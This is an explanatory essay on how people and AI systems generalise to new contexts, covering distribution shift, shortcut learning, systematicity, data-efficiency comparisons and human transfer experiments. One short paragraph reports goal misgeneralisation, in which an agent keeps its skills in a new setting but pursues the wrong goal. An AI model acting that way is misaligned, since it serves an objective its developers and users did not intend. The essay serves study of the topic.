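# How people and AI systems generalise to new contexts

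## What generalisation is and how it is measured

Generalisation means doing well on cases that the learner did not learn from. Psychologists study it in people and animals, and engineers study it in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn a task from examples instead of following hand-written rules. A pupil who can do only the sums in the textbook has not generalised, and neither has a spam filter that catches only the messages it has already seen.

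People and AI systems can give different answers to very simple questions. Suppose someone wants to get their car washed at a car wash 50 metres from home, and asks whether to walk or drive. A person answers that they have to drive, because the car has to be there. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) reproduces the replies of two large language models (programs that learn from text to produce text), Gemini and DeepSeek. Both replies recommended walking, which would be good advice for most errands 50 metres away, and one listed reasons why such a short drive is inefficient.

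*The Model Says Walk* (2026) describes a more careful test of the same question. The researchers put six wordings of it to seven models, with the car wash 100 metres away, and compared the probabilities that each model gave to "walk" and "drive" as its immediate answer. Under every wording, six models preferred walking and the seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving. Hiding or contradicting the distance moved every model towards driving, whereas altering the errand had small effects in no consistent direction. Still, the preference for walking was lower for the car wash than for a coffee shop, by a roughly fixed amount. No model chose driving at every distance, as it would have if it had treated the need for the car as decisive. The test, from March 2026, covers no later models and gave the models no room to reason before answering.

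Researchers disagree about what such failures mean. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual interpretation, that people generalise well from a few examples and cope with unfamiliar conditions, while systems that learn statistically struggle outside the range of their training. By contrast, *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that people and language models make similar mistakes on everyday questions, and that people tend to repeat their mistakes when asked the same question again, which general inattention cannot fully explain. A third view is that what AI has lacked is the ability to plan and set goals. Comparing these views requires a definition of generalisation that applies to any learner.

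### Error on new cases

Statistical learning theory supplies the standard definition. Let X be an input, such as a picture, and Y the right answer. Let f be the rule that the learner has arrived at, and let L be a loss, which for present purposes is 0 when f answers correctly and 1 when it does not. A distribution P describes how often each pair of input and answer turns up. The quantity of interest, which Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, call the true risk, is the expected loss on a fresh case:

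R(f, P) = E[L(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from P.

With this loss, R is simply the share of new cases that f gets wrong. Nobody can compute it, because nobody knows P exactly. Training therefore minimises a stand-in, the average loss over the n examples in hand:

(1/n) × [L(f(x₁), y₁) + … + L(f(xₙ), yₙ)].

The generalisation gap is the difference between the average loss on the examples and the true risk, R(f, P). A program that only stores its examples can bring the average loss to zero and still do no better than guessing on new cases. If the new cases come from the same distribution as the examples, and there are enough examples, the average approaches the true risk. This is why engineers hold back a random part of their data as a test set and use the error on it to estimate R(f, P).

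In use, though, cases often come from some other distribution Q. A medical model moves to another hospital, or a language model meets a law passed after its training. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the error in the new setting as the old error plus a price for the change:

R(f, Q) = R(f, P) + Δ.

Collecting more data from P shrinks the generalisation gap but need not reduce Δ. No method can keep Δ small in every case. To prove this, suppose some inputs occur in use but never in training, and consider two worlds in which the correct answers are the same for every training input but opposite for every new one. The training data are the same in both worlds, so the learner arrives at the same rule in both, and on each new input that rule is wrong in at least one of them.

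This argument applies to people as well as machines. Anyone who succeeds on kinds of cases they have not seen must be relying on assumptions that happen to fit those cases. Ilievski and colleagues attribute human success to common-sense expectations about physical things and other people, which come from evolution or experience.

It is possible to say more when the two settings are related. Zhao sets out a bound by Ben-David and collaborators for classifiers that choose between two answers:

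error in the new setting ≤ error in the old setting + ½d + λ.

Here d measures how much the two sets of inputs differ, judged by where the available classifiers disagree with one another. λ is the lowest combined error in the old and new settings that any one of these classifiers can reach. If λ is large, none of them does well in both settings, and making the inputs look more alike will not help.

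### Changes in inputs, rules and goals

A distribution shift is any difference between P and Q, but shifts differ in what they leave unchanged. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while the rule linking inputs to answers stays the same. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on images of dogs on grass and then given an image of a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, for which the correct label is still "dog".

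In a change of rule, or concept shift, the same input calls for a different answer. For example, a program that learned last year's tax rates will get the tax wrong on the same incomes this year if the rates have changed. Tamang and colleagues also count the arrival of new categories as concept shift, as when a classifier for cats and dogs is given a picture of a fox. The boundary between concept shift and covariate shift is not always clear. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the usual definition of concept shift breaks down when inputs in the new setting fall outside those seen in training. Training set no rule for those inputs, so the rule for them cannot be said to have changed. Many of the situations people call a "new context" involve such unseen inputs.

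The goal can also change, which in the notation above means a change in L, the standard of success. The trips to the coffee shop and the car wash may involve the same street, distance and transport options, but the better option differs because the errands have different goals. Systems that act in the world face this problem, while ordinary image classifiers hardly do because their makers fix their task permanently.

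A related failure can occur even when the intended goal stays the same. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines goal misgeneralisation as an agent keeping its capabilities in a new setting but pursuing the wrong goal. For example, the agent may still avoid obstacles competently but navigate to the wrong place. This can happen when features of the environment that were correlated with reward during training no longer are in the new setting.

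### The cow detector

An invented example shows how a system can pass the ordinary test and then fail badly. A detector has to decide whether a picture contains a cow, and half the pictures do. It can use two cues. Background (grass or no grass) gives the right answer on 95% of the training pictures. Shape gives it on 90%, because some cows stand half hidden behind fences and some horses look like cows from a distance. Training searches for the rule with the fewest errors, so the detector learns to use background. It then scores 95% on held-back pictures from the same farms, which seems to confirm that background was the right choice.

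Now suppose the detector is used on a coast where the cows stand on the beach and the grass is mostly empty. Because it relies on background, its accuracy falls from 95% to 5%. If it had relied on shape, its accuracy would have stayed at 90%.

The detector would still have failed if it had used both cues. In the training pictures, the odds that background is right are 19 to 1, and the odds for shape are 9 to 1. If the cues err independently, the best bet when they disagree is still to follow background, at odds of 19 to 9. Adding a few pictures from the coast would help more than adding a million from the same farms, which would make no difference. Once coastal pictures make up more than one in eighteen of the training set, background's overall accuracy drops below 90% and training switches to shape.

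An image classifier that relies on the background is using what researchers call a shortcut. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. They point out that a test drawn from the training distribution cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule. In a thought experiment from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), a network learns to classify green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels.

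Hermann, Mobahi and Fel (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, built artificial datasets in which they could vary separately how well a feature predicted the answer and how easily a network could extract it. Both properties affected which features the network relied on. A network may therefore rely on an image's background even when shape predicted the answer better in training, if the background is easier to extract.

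The effect also appears in photographs. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained a classifier on pictures from automatic wildlife cameras at ten sites in the American Southwest. They tested it on pictures taken on other days at the same sites, and on pictures from nine new sites in the same region with largely the same animals. The error rate was 19% at the familiar sites and 41% at the new ones.

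### Degrees of novelty

A new camera site is a modest novelty. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), which defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, proposes a scale for how far a system can generalise beyond what it has encountered.

| Degree | What the system can handle | Chollet's example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Cases with no uncertainty, all covered in advance | Playing tic-tac-toe by working through every position |
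| Local | New cases from a known distribution, within one task or a fixed set | Telling unseen pictures of cats from pictures of dogs |
| Broad | A wide category of related tasks, including situations its makers could not foresee | A robot that can make coffee in a kitchen it has never entered |
| Extreme | Entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones | People, and possibly other intelligent species |

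In 2019, Chollet placed machine learning at the local level and thought that arguably no AI system had reached the broad level. His scale is still more useful than those assessments, which were about systems now several generations old.

Chollet also distinguished generalisation to cases that are new to the system ("system-centric") from generalisation to cases that are new to its developer as well ("developer-aware"). The difference matters because developers can put their own understanding into a program. In the 1960s, a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests, using a method its author had worked out and written in. Training data can have a similar effect. With enough practice material for a known test, a developer can, in Chollet's phrase, "buy" almost any level of skill, and the score is then weak evidence of how the system would handle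 a task nobody had prepared it for. Chollet argues that people generalise in both senses, since they also cope with situations that none of their ancestors faced during evolution.

### How developers build and run a current model

The cow detector had a clear training distribution, but a present-day language model's is much harder to identify because the model learns in stages and can also adjust while in use.

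The first stage is pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. The network's behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Pretraining teaches it language and a great deal of knowledge. Outsiders seldom know exactly what the text contained, so they can rarely be sure that a given problem is new to the network.

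Reinforcement learning follows, usually after some training on examples of good answers. The model produces answers or actions, each receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right, or from a second model. Zhao explains that developers fit this second model to people's judgements about which of two answers is better. Improvements are increasingly concentrated in work after pretraining, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of that year's International AI Safety Report.

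*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) tested how much reinforcement learning can add in a context that pretraining hardly covered. It used small models and artificial arithmetic problems that could be set in different stories, such as one about a zoo or a school. Half of the reinforcement learning used the less familiar story. When none or only 0.1% of the pretraining examples used that story, the skill did not carry over to it. When 1% did, all of them very easy, the models learned to solve even the hardest problems in that story. The models had 100 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, so the threshold may be different for large ones. As with the cow detector, a small amount of variety early on made a large difference later.

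A trained model can reason before answering by writing out intermediate steps, and it may try several approaches. Its weights do not change, but the text it has already written affects what it writes next. This is a form of test-time adaptation, which means adjusting to a task while solving it.

A model can also act as an agent. Software called a harness repeatedly gives the model observations, such as the contents of a screen or a program's output, carries out the action it chooses, and returns the result. The harness may also keep notes, because the model's context window limits how much text it can process at once. An agent's score therefore depends on both the model and the harness. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses only single questions so that its results reflect the model alone.

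### What to measure

The dispute about people and machines turns on three quantities, and a system can do well on one of them and poorly on another.

The most direct measure of generalisation is accuracy under change, which compares test results in the old setting with results in the new one. Researchers can look at either the accuracy in the new setting or the drop from the old one, and the two can point to different conclusions. When Beery and colleagues cropped their wildlife pictures to the animal, removing most of the background, the error at new sites fell from 41% to 20%. But the error at familiar sites fell further in proportion, from 19% to 8%, so the relative increase in error from moving to a new site rose from 115% to 140%. Whether cropping improved generalisation therefore depends on the measure used. Someone who has to use the detector presumably cares more about the 20% error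 at new sites.

Sample efficiency, meaning how much experience a learner needs to reach a given level, is harder to compare between people and machines because it is unclear which experience to count. Counting only the last few examples makes both look more efficient than they are. A person may learn to recognise a new animal from one picture, but Ilievski and colleagues note that this relies on lifelong experience of regularities in nature. A language model may pick up a new task from two examples in its context window, but only after pretraining on more text than anyone could read.

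Testing a model on several versions of one problem shows whether it succeeded because it understood the problem or because of something in the wording. Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, in families of four closely related versions, starting from questions that at least one model had got wrong. The five best of the 18 models they tested answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a family counted only if the model succeeded across repeated runs and related versions, those five averaged 85.8%. Random errors would explain part of that drop, since a model that is right 97% of the time and makes errors at random gets four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. Weaker models dropped much further. Across all 18, the gap between solving a family at least once and solving it consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

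## The case that people generalise far better than machine learning

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the AI company SSI, stated this view bluntly in November 2025. He told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that AI models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

Sutskever was puzzled that models did very well on hard tests but had far less effect on the economy than their scores suggested, and that they could fail in strange ways in ordinary use. He described a coding assistant that fixes one bug by introducing a second and, when the user complains about the second, brings back the first. He partly blamed how developers choose training material. Pretraining uses all the text available, so developers have little to choose. Reinforcement learning requires someone to design the tasks, and Sutskever suspects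 that developers take their ideas from the tests on which they want the next model to score well. A model that generalises poorly would then improve on those tests and little else.

Sutskever compared this to two students of competitive programming, in which people solve set problems against the clock. One practises for 10,000 hours, works through every known problem and becomes one of the best in the world. The other practises for 100 hours and also does really well. Patel agreed that the second student will probably have the better career. Sutskever said that models are like the first student, but more extreme, because developers collect every contest problem ever set and then generate variations to train them on. When Patel asked what the second student had been doing before those 100 hours, Sutskever answered only that such people have "it", so the analogy describes the difference without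 explaining it.

Sutskever's other main example was a teenager who learns to drive in about ten hours. Nobody scores each action, but the learner can tell how badly it is going and correct for it. Sutskever attributed this to a reliable inner sense of how well one is doing. He conceded that driving is an imperfect example, because evolution may have given people excellent vision. He thought that at five, when he was excited about cars, he could already recognise them well enough to drive, although a child that age spends most of the day at home and sees little variety.

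This is why Sutskever put more weight on mathematics and coding. Inborn knowledge could explain why people quickly and reliably learn a skill that was useful to their ancestors for millions of years, but those ancestors did not write software. He concluded that if people learn well in a field that did not exist until recently, they may "have just better machine learning, period".

Patel pointed out that models already outperform the average person at mathematics and coding. This is compatible with Sutskever's argument, which is about how much experience a learner needs, not the level it reaches. Patel also distinguished people's sample efficiency from the fact that they are easier to teach. A senior researcher can teach a junior one a way of thinking by showing them some code and talking through a problem. Teaching a model the same thing tends to require an automatic check on its answers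 and a purpose-built series of exercises.

Sutskever said he had opinions about what the better learning method is but could not discuss them publicly, so an account of how people might generalise better than machine learning does has to come from cognitive science.

### Concepts, causes and analogies

Ilievski and colleagues distinguish three ways in which people take knowledge beyond the cases they learned from. In abstraction, a person forms a general idea from particular cases, as a child does after meeting several dogs. In extension, the person applies the idea to a new case, such as an unfamiliar breed. In analogy, the person reshapes the idea to fit a different subject. For example, a pupil who understands water in pipes can reason about electric current by treating voltage like pressure. The comparison works because the parts are related in similar ways, even though water and electricity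 look nothing alike.

People also adjust their concepts to the context. Ilievski and colleagues cite a classic experiment by the linguist William Labov, in which people might call the same vessel a cup, a bowl or a vase depending on whether they imagined it holding soup or flowers.

Causal knowledge also helps people generalise. According to Ilievski and colleagues, there is good evidence that people reason about what causes things rather than relying only on which things occur together. Someone who knows that standing on grass does not make an animal a cow would not repeat the cow detector's mistake on the beach. Finding causal variables in raw data such as pixels is still hard for machine learning.

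A review of vision research, *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?*, describes a test in which people and convolutional networks learned new objects from fewer than ten pictures of each. People learned faster than the strongest of these networks, which were then the standard kind for images but are now old. In another experiment, people saw a single example of an unfamiliar shape and drew new members of the same category. Their drawings varied a great deal but had a lot in common, so one example was enough to give them a shared idea of the category.

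In the view of Ilievski and colleagues, no single machine method has the same combination of strengths as people. Statistical methods, which include language models, extract patterns from large amounts of data. Rule-based methods work with explicit statements. For example, a program that knows who is whose parent can learn from a few cases that a grandparent is a parent of a parent, then apply the rule to any family. Instance-based methods store past cases and answer a new one by finding the most similar. Ilievski and colleagues rate each type of method as either having or lacking a property, and four of their ratings are relevant to the comparison with people.

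| Property | Statistical | Rule-based | Instance-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns from a few examples | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copes with noise and distribution shift | No | No | Yes |
| Recombines known parts | No | Yes | No |
| Handles complex data, such as images with text | Yes | No | No |

On this account, people are good at the first three. Each machine family has weaknesses as well as strengths. Rules work only where someone can write down a theory of the subject with reasonable effort, and stored cases help only if the program has a suitable measure of similarity.

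The ratings describe families of methods, and they fit current language models poorly. Ilievski and colleagues credit language models with "remarkable capabilities" for learning from a few examples in the prompt, which is hard to reconcile with the "No" in the first row. They argue that nobody has shown why this should work on entirely new tasks, so developers may be overestimating it. That is a fair criticism of the theory, but it does not show that the models fail. They also admit that scientists do not yet understand human generalisation well enough to copy it.

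### The number game

One small part of human generalisation has a precise theory. Suppose a computer program accepts some of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 and rejects the rest. Four numbers picked at random from those it accepts are 16, 8, 2 and 64. Most people conclude at once that the program accepts the powers of two, although the four numbers would also fit a program that accepts all even numbers, or every number below 80.

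In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, the psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum gave eight people puzzles of this kind and asked them how likely the program was to accept each of 30 other numbers. After seeing only 16, they gave vague ratings, with 8 somewhat likelier than 9, and 17 likelier than 87. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated nearly every number close to 1 if it was a power of two and close to 0 if it wasn't. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, which follow no simple rule, they favoured nearby numbers, and their ratings fell below one half about two or three steps outside the range they had seen.

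Tenenbaum explained all three patterns with one calculation. Let h be a possible rule, and let |h| be how many numbers satisfy it. If the examples are random picks from those numbers, then the probability of seeing n particular examples is

P(examples | h) = (1/|h|)ⁿ if they all satisfy h, and 0 otherwise.

There are 6 powers of two up to 100 and 50 even numbers. A single example, 16, has probability 1/6 under the first rule and 1/50 under the second, which favours powers of two by about 8 to 1. Every further example multiplies the ratio by the same amount:

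(50/6)⁴ ≈ 4,800.

If the program accepted all even numbers, four random picks would all be powers of two only about once in 4,800 tries. Four such examples can therefore overcome a strong initial belief. Someone who began by thinking "even numbers" 100 times more likely than "powers of two" would still favour even numbers by 12 to 1 after the first example, but would favour powers of two by 48 to 1 after the fourth.

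When the examples are 16, 23, 19 and 20, the possible rules are much closer in size. The range from 16 to 23 contains eight numbers and the range from 15 to 24 contains ten, so four examples favour the smaller range by only (10/8)⁴, or about 2.4 to 1. Many ranges remain plausible, so the learner has to average over them, and generalisation declines gradually instead of stopping at a sharp edge.

The predictions of the full calculation accounted for 91% of the variation in people's ratings. A version that ignored the size of the rules accounted for 74%, and one that picked the smallest rule accounted for 47%. The same approach worked for learning words. Tenenbaum showed people photographs and told them, for instance, that three dalmatians were "blickets". After one example, people were unsure how far the word extended, but after three they chose the narrowest category that fitted.

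The calculation explains how people can learn a rule from just four examples, but it also shows that the inference depends on which rules they already find plausible. The only numbers that satisfy the rule "powers of two except 4 and 32" are the four in the puzzle, so the formula favours it over "powers of two" by (6/4)⁴, or about 5 to 1. Nobody gives that answer, because nobody finds the rule plausible to begin with. Tenenbaum's model avoids it only because he left such rules off its list of about 5,000 candidates. The people in the experiment had years of arithmetic lessons to draw on, and any machine with similar expectations could make the same inference. The number game doesn't show where a learner gets good expectations or how much experience that takes.

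### The systematicity argument

Some philosophers have argued that no amount of experience would let a neural network generalise as people do, or at least that experience could not explain what is distinctive about human thought. The best-known version of this argument is in Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They were arguing against connectionists, who model the mind as a network of simple units that pass activation to one another.

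Fodor and Pylyshyn observe that any English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. They call this property systematicity. Systematicity would be surprising if people learned languages by memorising a phrase book, since they could memorise any entry without the others. A tourist might know the phrase for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" and be unable to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat.

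The obvious explanation is that sentences have parts. Someone who knows that "John" and "the girl" are noun phrases, and that a noun phrase, a verb and another noun phrase make a sentence, can form both "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn extend this to thought. They argue that because people who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, the two thoughts must share parts too.

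Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that networks have nothing that plays the role of parts. Suppose a network represents the belief that John loves Mary by switching on three features: John as the one who acts, loving, and Mary as the one acted upon. To add the belief that Bill hates Sally, it switches on three more. But the same six features would also represent the belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary, because nothing records who goes with which verb. One could add a separate feature for every combination, such as "John as lover of Mary", but the number of features would become enormous. Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that a network could run a conventional symbol-processing program, just as a computer chip does. In that case, they say, the symbols would explain thought and the network would only be the hardware.

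The related argument from productivity holds that people can in principle understand sentences of unlimited length. Connectionists could deny this because nobody ever does so. Fodor and Pylyshyn preferred to argue from systematicity because that argument relies only on what speakers can clearly do.

### A network that passes the test

For decades both sides relied heavily on thought experiments. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, gave people and a neural network the same test. They invented a small language whose words stand for coloured circles or for operations on them. In one version "dax" means a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. "Fep" shows the circle before it three times, so "dax fep" gives three reds. "Blicket" puts the colour after it between two of the colour before it, so "wif blicket dax"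 gives green, red, green. "Kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after. A learner who has grasped these rules can work out that "wif blicket dax kiki lug" gives blue, green, red, green.

Twenty-five people studied 14 examples, which stayed on the screen, and then answered 10 new instructions. They gave exactly the right sequence of coloured circles 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% of the time when the answer was longer than any they had studied. Random guessing would get a two-circle answer right 2.8% of the time. In about a quarter of the wrong answers, people treated every word as a colour and gave one circle for each word.

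The network was a transformer, the design behind today's language models, but had only about 1.4 million weights. Lake and Baroni's innovation was the training, which they call meta-learning for compositionality. They generated 100,000 practice rounds, each with its own made-up grammar, so that a word might name a colour in one round and an operation in the next. In each round the network received some worked examples and had to answer new instructions. Because memorised meanings would not carry over to later rounds, the network had to learn how to infer meanings from examples and combine them. Lake and Baroni then fixed the weights and tested the network on the language from the human experiment, whose grammar they had kept out of training.

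The best of ten trained networks got every instruction right when it gave its most probable answer. When it drew its answers at random in proportion to their probabilities, it was right 82.4% of the time, and 77.8% on the longer sequences. The perfect score is better evidence of skill than the closeness of these lower scores to the human figures, because Lake and Baroni had mixed human-like mistakes into the training answers at roughly the rate that people made them.

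The training also made a large difference on SCAN, a standard test in which a program translates commands into actions. In one task, the program gets a single example of "jump" and must then translate commands such as "jump around right twice". An ordinary transformer got 99.27% of these wrong, compared with 0.22% after the new training.

Lake and Baroni reported that their network failed every time on longer SCAN sequences and on three kinds of unfamiliar sentence structure in another benchmark. They concluded that it can handle new words and combinations if the problem as a whole resembles the practice rounds, but that it cannot go beyond the range of that practice. Their preliminary tests in 2023 suggested that systematicity was still at least an open question for GPT-4, then a leading language model.

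A standard network with no added symbolic machinery can recombine known parts as well as people do in at least one demanding task, so the flat claim that networks cannot do this is wrong. In a later paper, *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, a network with similar training also handled combinations of colours and animals that were missing from its study examples. Like people, it did better when related examples came in blocks. Fodor and Pylyshyn could still reply that training had caused the network to build something equivalent to symbols inside itself, and it is impossible to tell from the network's answers alone whether this happened.

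Their demand for an explanation is also still partly justified. The same network design was systematic after one kind of training and did very badly after another, so the design alone does not guarantee systematicity. If human brains are networks of this sort, something must ensure that every normal speaker ends up systematic. Lake and Baroni suggest that practice may do this, since children are not born with an adult's ability to combine words and they get better at learning new words as they grow. They accept that no child learns from a stream of artificial grammars. The network went through its 100,000 rounds 50 times, while the people in their experiment took 23 minutes on average but had been using language all their lives.

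### Words heard and words read

Estimates of how much language people take in are fairly consistent. Educating Silicon's *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* (2024) puts the total at 25 to 50 million words by the age of five. By twenty, someone who also reads about a book a week would have taken in 100 to 200 million. Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues gathered more direct evidence for *The Richness of Experience* (2026) by recording family homes for 12 to 14 hours a day over most of a child's first 1,000 days. Transcripts of the speech near each of eight children came to between 6 and 27 million words.

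Language models are trained on far more text. Frank (2023) puts the figure for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, at half a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). According to gentic.news' *The Intelligence Gap*, the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun puts the figure for the largest models at about 30 trillion words. That is at least 150,000 times as many words as the twenty-year-old has encountered.

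This ratio does not measure sample efficiency, though, because the two learners end up with different knowledge and skills. A large model has learned law, medicine and dozens of languages, and no twenty-year-old knows as much. Sutskever accepts that a fifteen-year-old knows much less than a model, but claims that the teenager knows it more deeply and would not make some of the mistakes that models make. A proper comparison would measure how much text a model needs to learn one particular human skill.

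Raviv and colleagues came close to doing this for a very early skill. They trained a separate network on each child's recordings, in the order the child had heard them. At the end of each simulated day, the network also replayed some earlier speech, to imitate what sleep may do for memory. The network started with random weights and no knowledge of speech sounds or word boundaries, but it picked out thousands of words, and its progress over time resembled the child's.

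The result suggests that a network can find words in speech without trillions of examples or inborn knowledge of language. It is weaker evidence about understanding, because a sequence of sounds counted as learned once the network could predict it reliably, which does not require knowing what the word refers to. Raviv and colleagues also trained the network on clean synthetic speech made from the transcripts instead of the noisy original recordings, and used three adjustable settings to capture differences between the children.

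LeCun's own comparison includes what children see as well as the words they hear. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes alone, or a little under two megabytes a second. The total is roughly the same as the amount of text used to train the largest models. If visual input counts, children learn from at least as much data as models do, but less of it is language. However, bytes are a crude measure of how much there is to learn, because much of what a child sees in one second is the same as in the second before. Sutskever's remark about five-year-olds who spend their days at home applies here too.

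Frank's possible explanations for the gap include children's sight and other senses, the concepts they already have, and their conversations with other people. Gert Westermann, a psychologist quoted in Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language*, emphasises that children take an active part in learning. A toddler can choose an example by pointing at something and hearing its name, but a model trained on text collected in advance cannot choose its examples.

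### Evolution as pretraining

The most serious objection to all these comparisons is that they count a person's learning only from birth. A network begins with random weights, whereas a baby begins with a brain that evolution has shaped over hundreds of millions of years. Perhaps evolution did the equivalent of pretraining, and a person's lifetime corresponds only to the short fine-tuning stage that follows.

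Research on networks gives the objection some support. According to the review *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks*, ordinary deep learning starts with only weak expectations, so it needs too much data to be a plausible model of natural behaviour. Training a network on a wide range of tasks gives it strong expectations about new ones. Lake and Baroni's network, for example, learned extremely slowly if its practice rounds are counted, but after them it needed only 14 examples of a new language, the same number as people.

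However, the human genome limits how much evolution can have passed on. It has about three billion letters, each of which is one of four, so it can carry at most about 750 megabytes. That is less than a hundred-thousandth of the 10¹⁴ bytes of text in LeCun's comparison. Evolution could have passed on a few very useful expectations, for instance about objects and other people, together with a good method of learning, but not anything like the contents of a library. Sutskever similarly describes evolution's contribution as a small amount of the most useful information possible.

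His argument from mathematics and coding is meant to show that the method matters more than the expectations. It makes inborn knowledge of algebra or software very unlikely, but it is weaker against expectations general enough to help with both old and new skills. For example, someone who has spent years combining words into sentences may find it easier to combine symbols into formulas, even if none of their ancestors ever saw a formula. Lake and Baroni point out that mathematics, logic and programming take years of education, which is hard to reconcile with the student who needs only 100 hours.

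Both sides could also be right, because evolution could have produced a better learning method. An employer who wants to know whether an AI system will learn an unfamiliar job as quickly as a new recruit has no reason to care where the recruit's advantage came from, but it matters a good deal to researchers. If the advantage lies mainly in general expectations, broader training might supply them, as it did on a small scale for Lake and Baroni. If it lies in the learning method, more training of the present kind could keep raising scores while leaving models slow to learn anything new.

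Sutskever takes the second view, but he regards people as proof that a better learning method exists, and expects that it can be built for machines. The one obstacle he mentioned was that human neurons may do more computation than researchers think, which would make the method harder to reproduce.

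## The case that the contrast is overstated

Sutskever's argument assumes that people readily use what they know in new situations. Psychologists call this transfer, and describe it as near or far depending on how different the two tasks or settings are. After a century of experiments they still disagree about how often far transfer happens, and in some well-known experiments people did poorly. The case that the contrast is overstated rests partly on those results and partly on the possibility that a machine with broad enough training does not need to generalise in the way people do.

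### The general and the doctor

In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave students a puzzle about a doctor who must destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Fewer than one student in ten found it unaided.

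In one experiment, 27 students memorised three stories. In one story, a general wants to capture a fortress, but a large force would set off the mines on the roads leading to it. He divides his army into small groups, which take different roads and arrive together. After a break of a few minutes, the students tried to solve the doctor's problem. Of the 12 who were told that one of the stories might give them a hint, 11 solved it. Of the 15 who were not told, only 3 did, and 2 of those gave partial solutions and said they had not considered using the stories. Both groups had remembered the story about equally well, so most of the students without the hint had the knowledge they needed but did not use it.

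Gick and Holyoak then tried to make the connection easier to notice. When they removed the two irrelevant stories, 41% of students solved the problem before receiving a hint. Other students read the story while working on the doctor's problem, but this did not help them notice its relevance. In a further experiment, 22 students came up with the general's solution themselves. Although they were told that it might help with the next problem, only 9 found even part of the doctor's solution.

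The groups were small, but the effect of the hint is well supported. In Pedone's (2001) summary of Gick and Holyoak's early experiments, about 10% of participants succeeded with no story and 30% with one, and roughly another 50% succeeded after a hint. Bauernschmidt replicated the benefit of the hint in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*. People sometimes manage without a hint. Christensen and Schunn (2005) found that participants who had failed to solve a puzzle used a related clue they came across later, although nobody had told them it was relevant.

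Ilievski and colleagues listed analogy as one of the human strengths. These experiments suggest that people are good at working out an analogy once they know which two things to compare, but much worse at noticing that there is a comparison to make. This matters when comparing people with language models, because a prompt with worked examples is like the condition with the hint, in that it directs the model to the relevant comparison.

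### Four cards

The psychologist Peter Wason devised a logic puzzle that most people get wrong. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. People have to say which cards they need to turn over to check the rule. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break it. According to *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*, 5 of the first 128 students to try the puzzle got it right, and 46% chose A and 4.

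In 1982, Richard Griggs and James Cox of the University of Florida replaced the letters and numbers with drinkers and their ages. The rule became that anyone drinking beer must be over the legal age. If the cards show a beer, a soft drink, a 25-year-old and a 16-year-old, people have to check the beer and the 16-year-old. The logic is the same as before, but Nautilus reports that 75% of people solved this version in one experiment. InThinking's *Cox and Griggs (1982)*, a summary for school students, gives figures for 144 undergraduates who each tried three versions. The abstract version was solved by 3%, a version with an odd rule about the age of people wearing blue by 43%, and the beer version by 60%.

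Familiar subject matter does not always help people reason well. Griggs and Cox also tried rules about travel and postage that had helped people in earlier experiments, but these did not help their American students, according to Psychology in Action's *Psychology Classics*. Leda Cosmides proposed that people reason better about social rules that let them take a benefit only if they meet some condition. She found that such rules helped a great deal even when they were unfamiliar and bizarre, as the University of Pennsylvania's *Leda Cosmides and the Wason Selection Task* explains. Platt and Griggs replicated this in *Darwinian algorithms and the Wason selection task* (1993).

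Cosmides's result counts partly against both sides. People evidently do not apply one general logic to every subject, but they do generalise, since they can look for cheats in a society they have never heard of.

In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) gave newly written card puzzles to people and to language models of the time, including GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2. Each had to choose exactly two of the four cards, so guessing would succeed one time in six. People overall did not do significantly better than chance. The slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance on realistic rules but not on arbitrary ones. The models also did better on realistic rules, and the larger ones generally did better than the people. The comparison was not quite even, because people could click on one card and think again, whereas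 the models had to give both cards at once.

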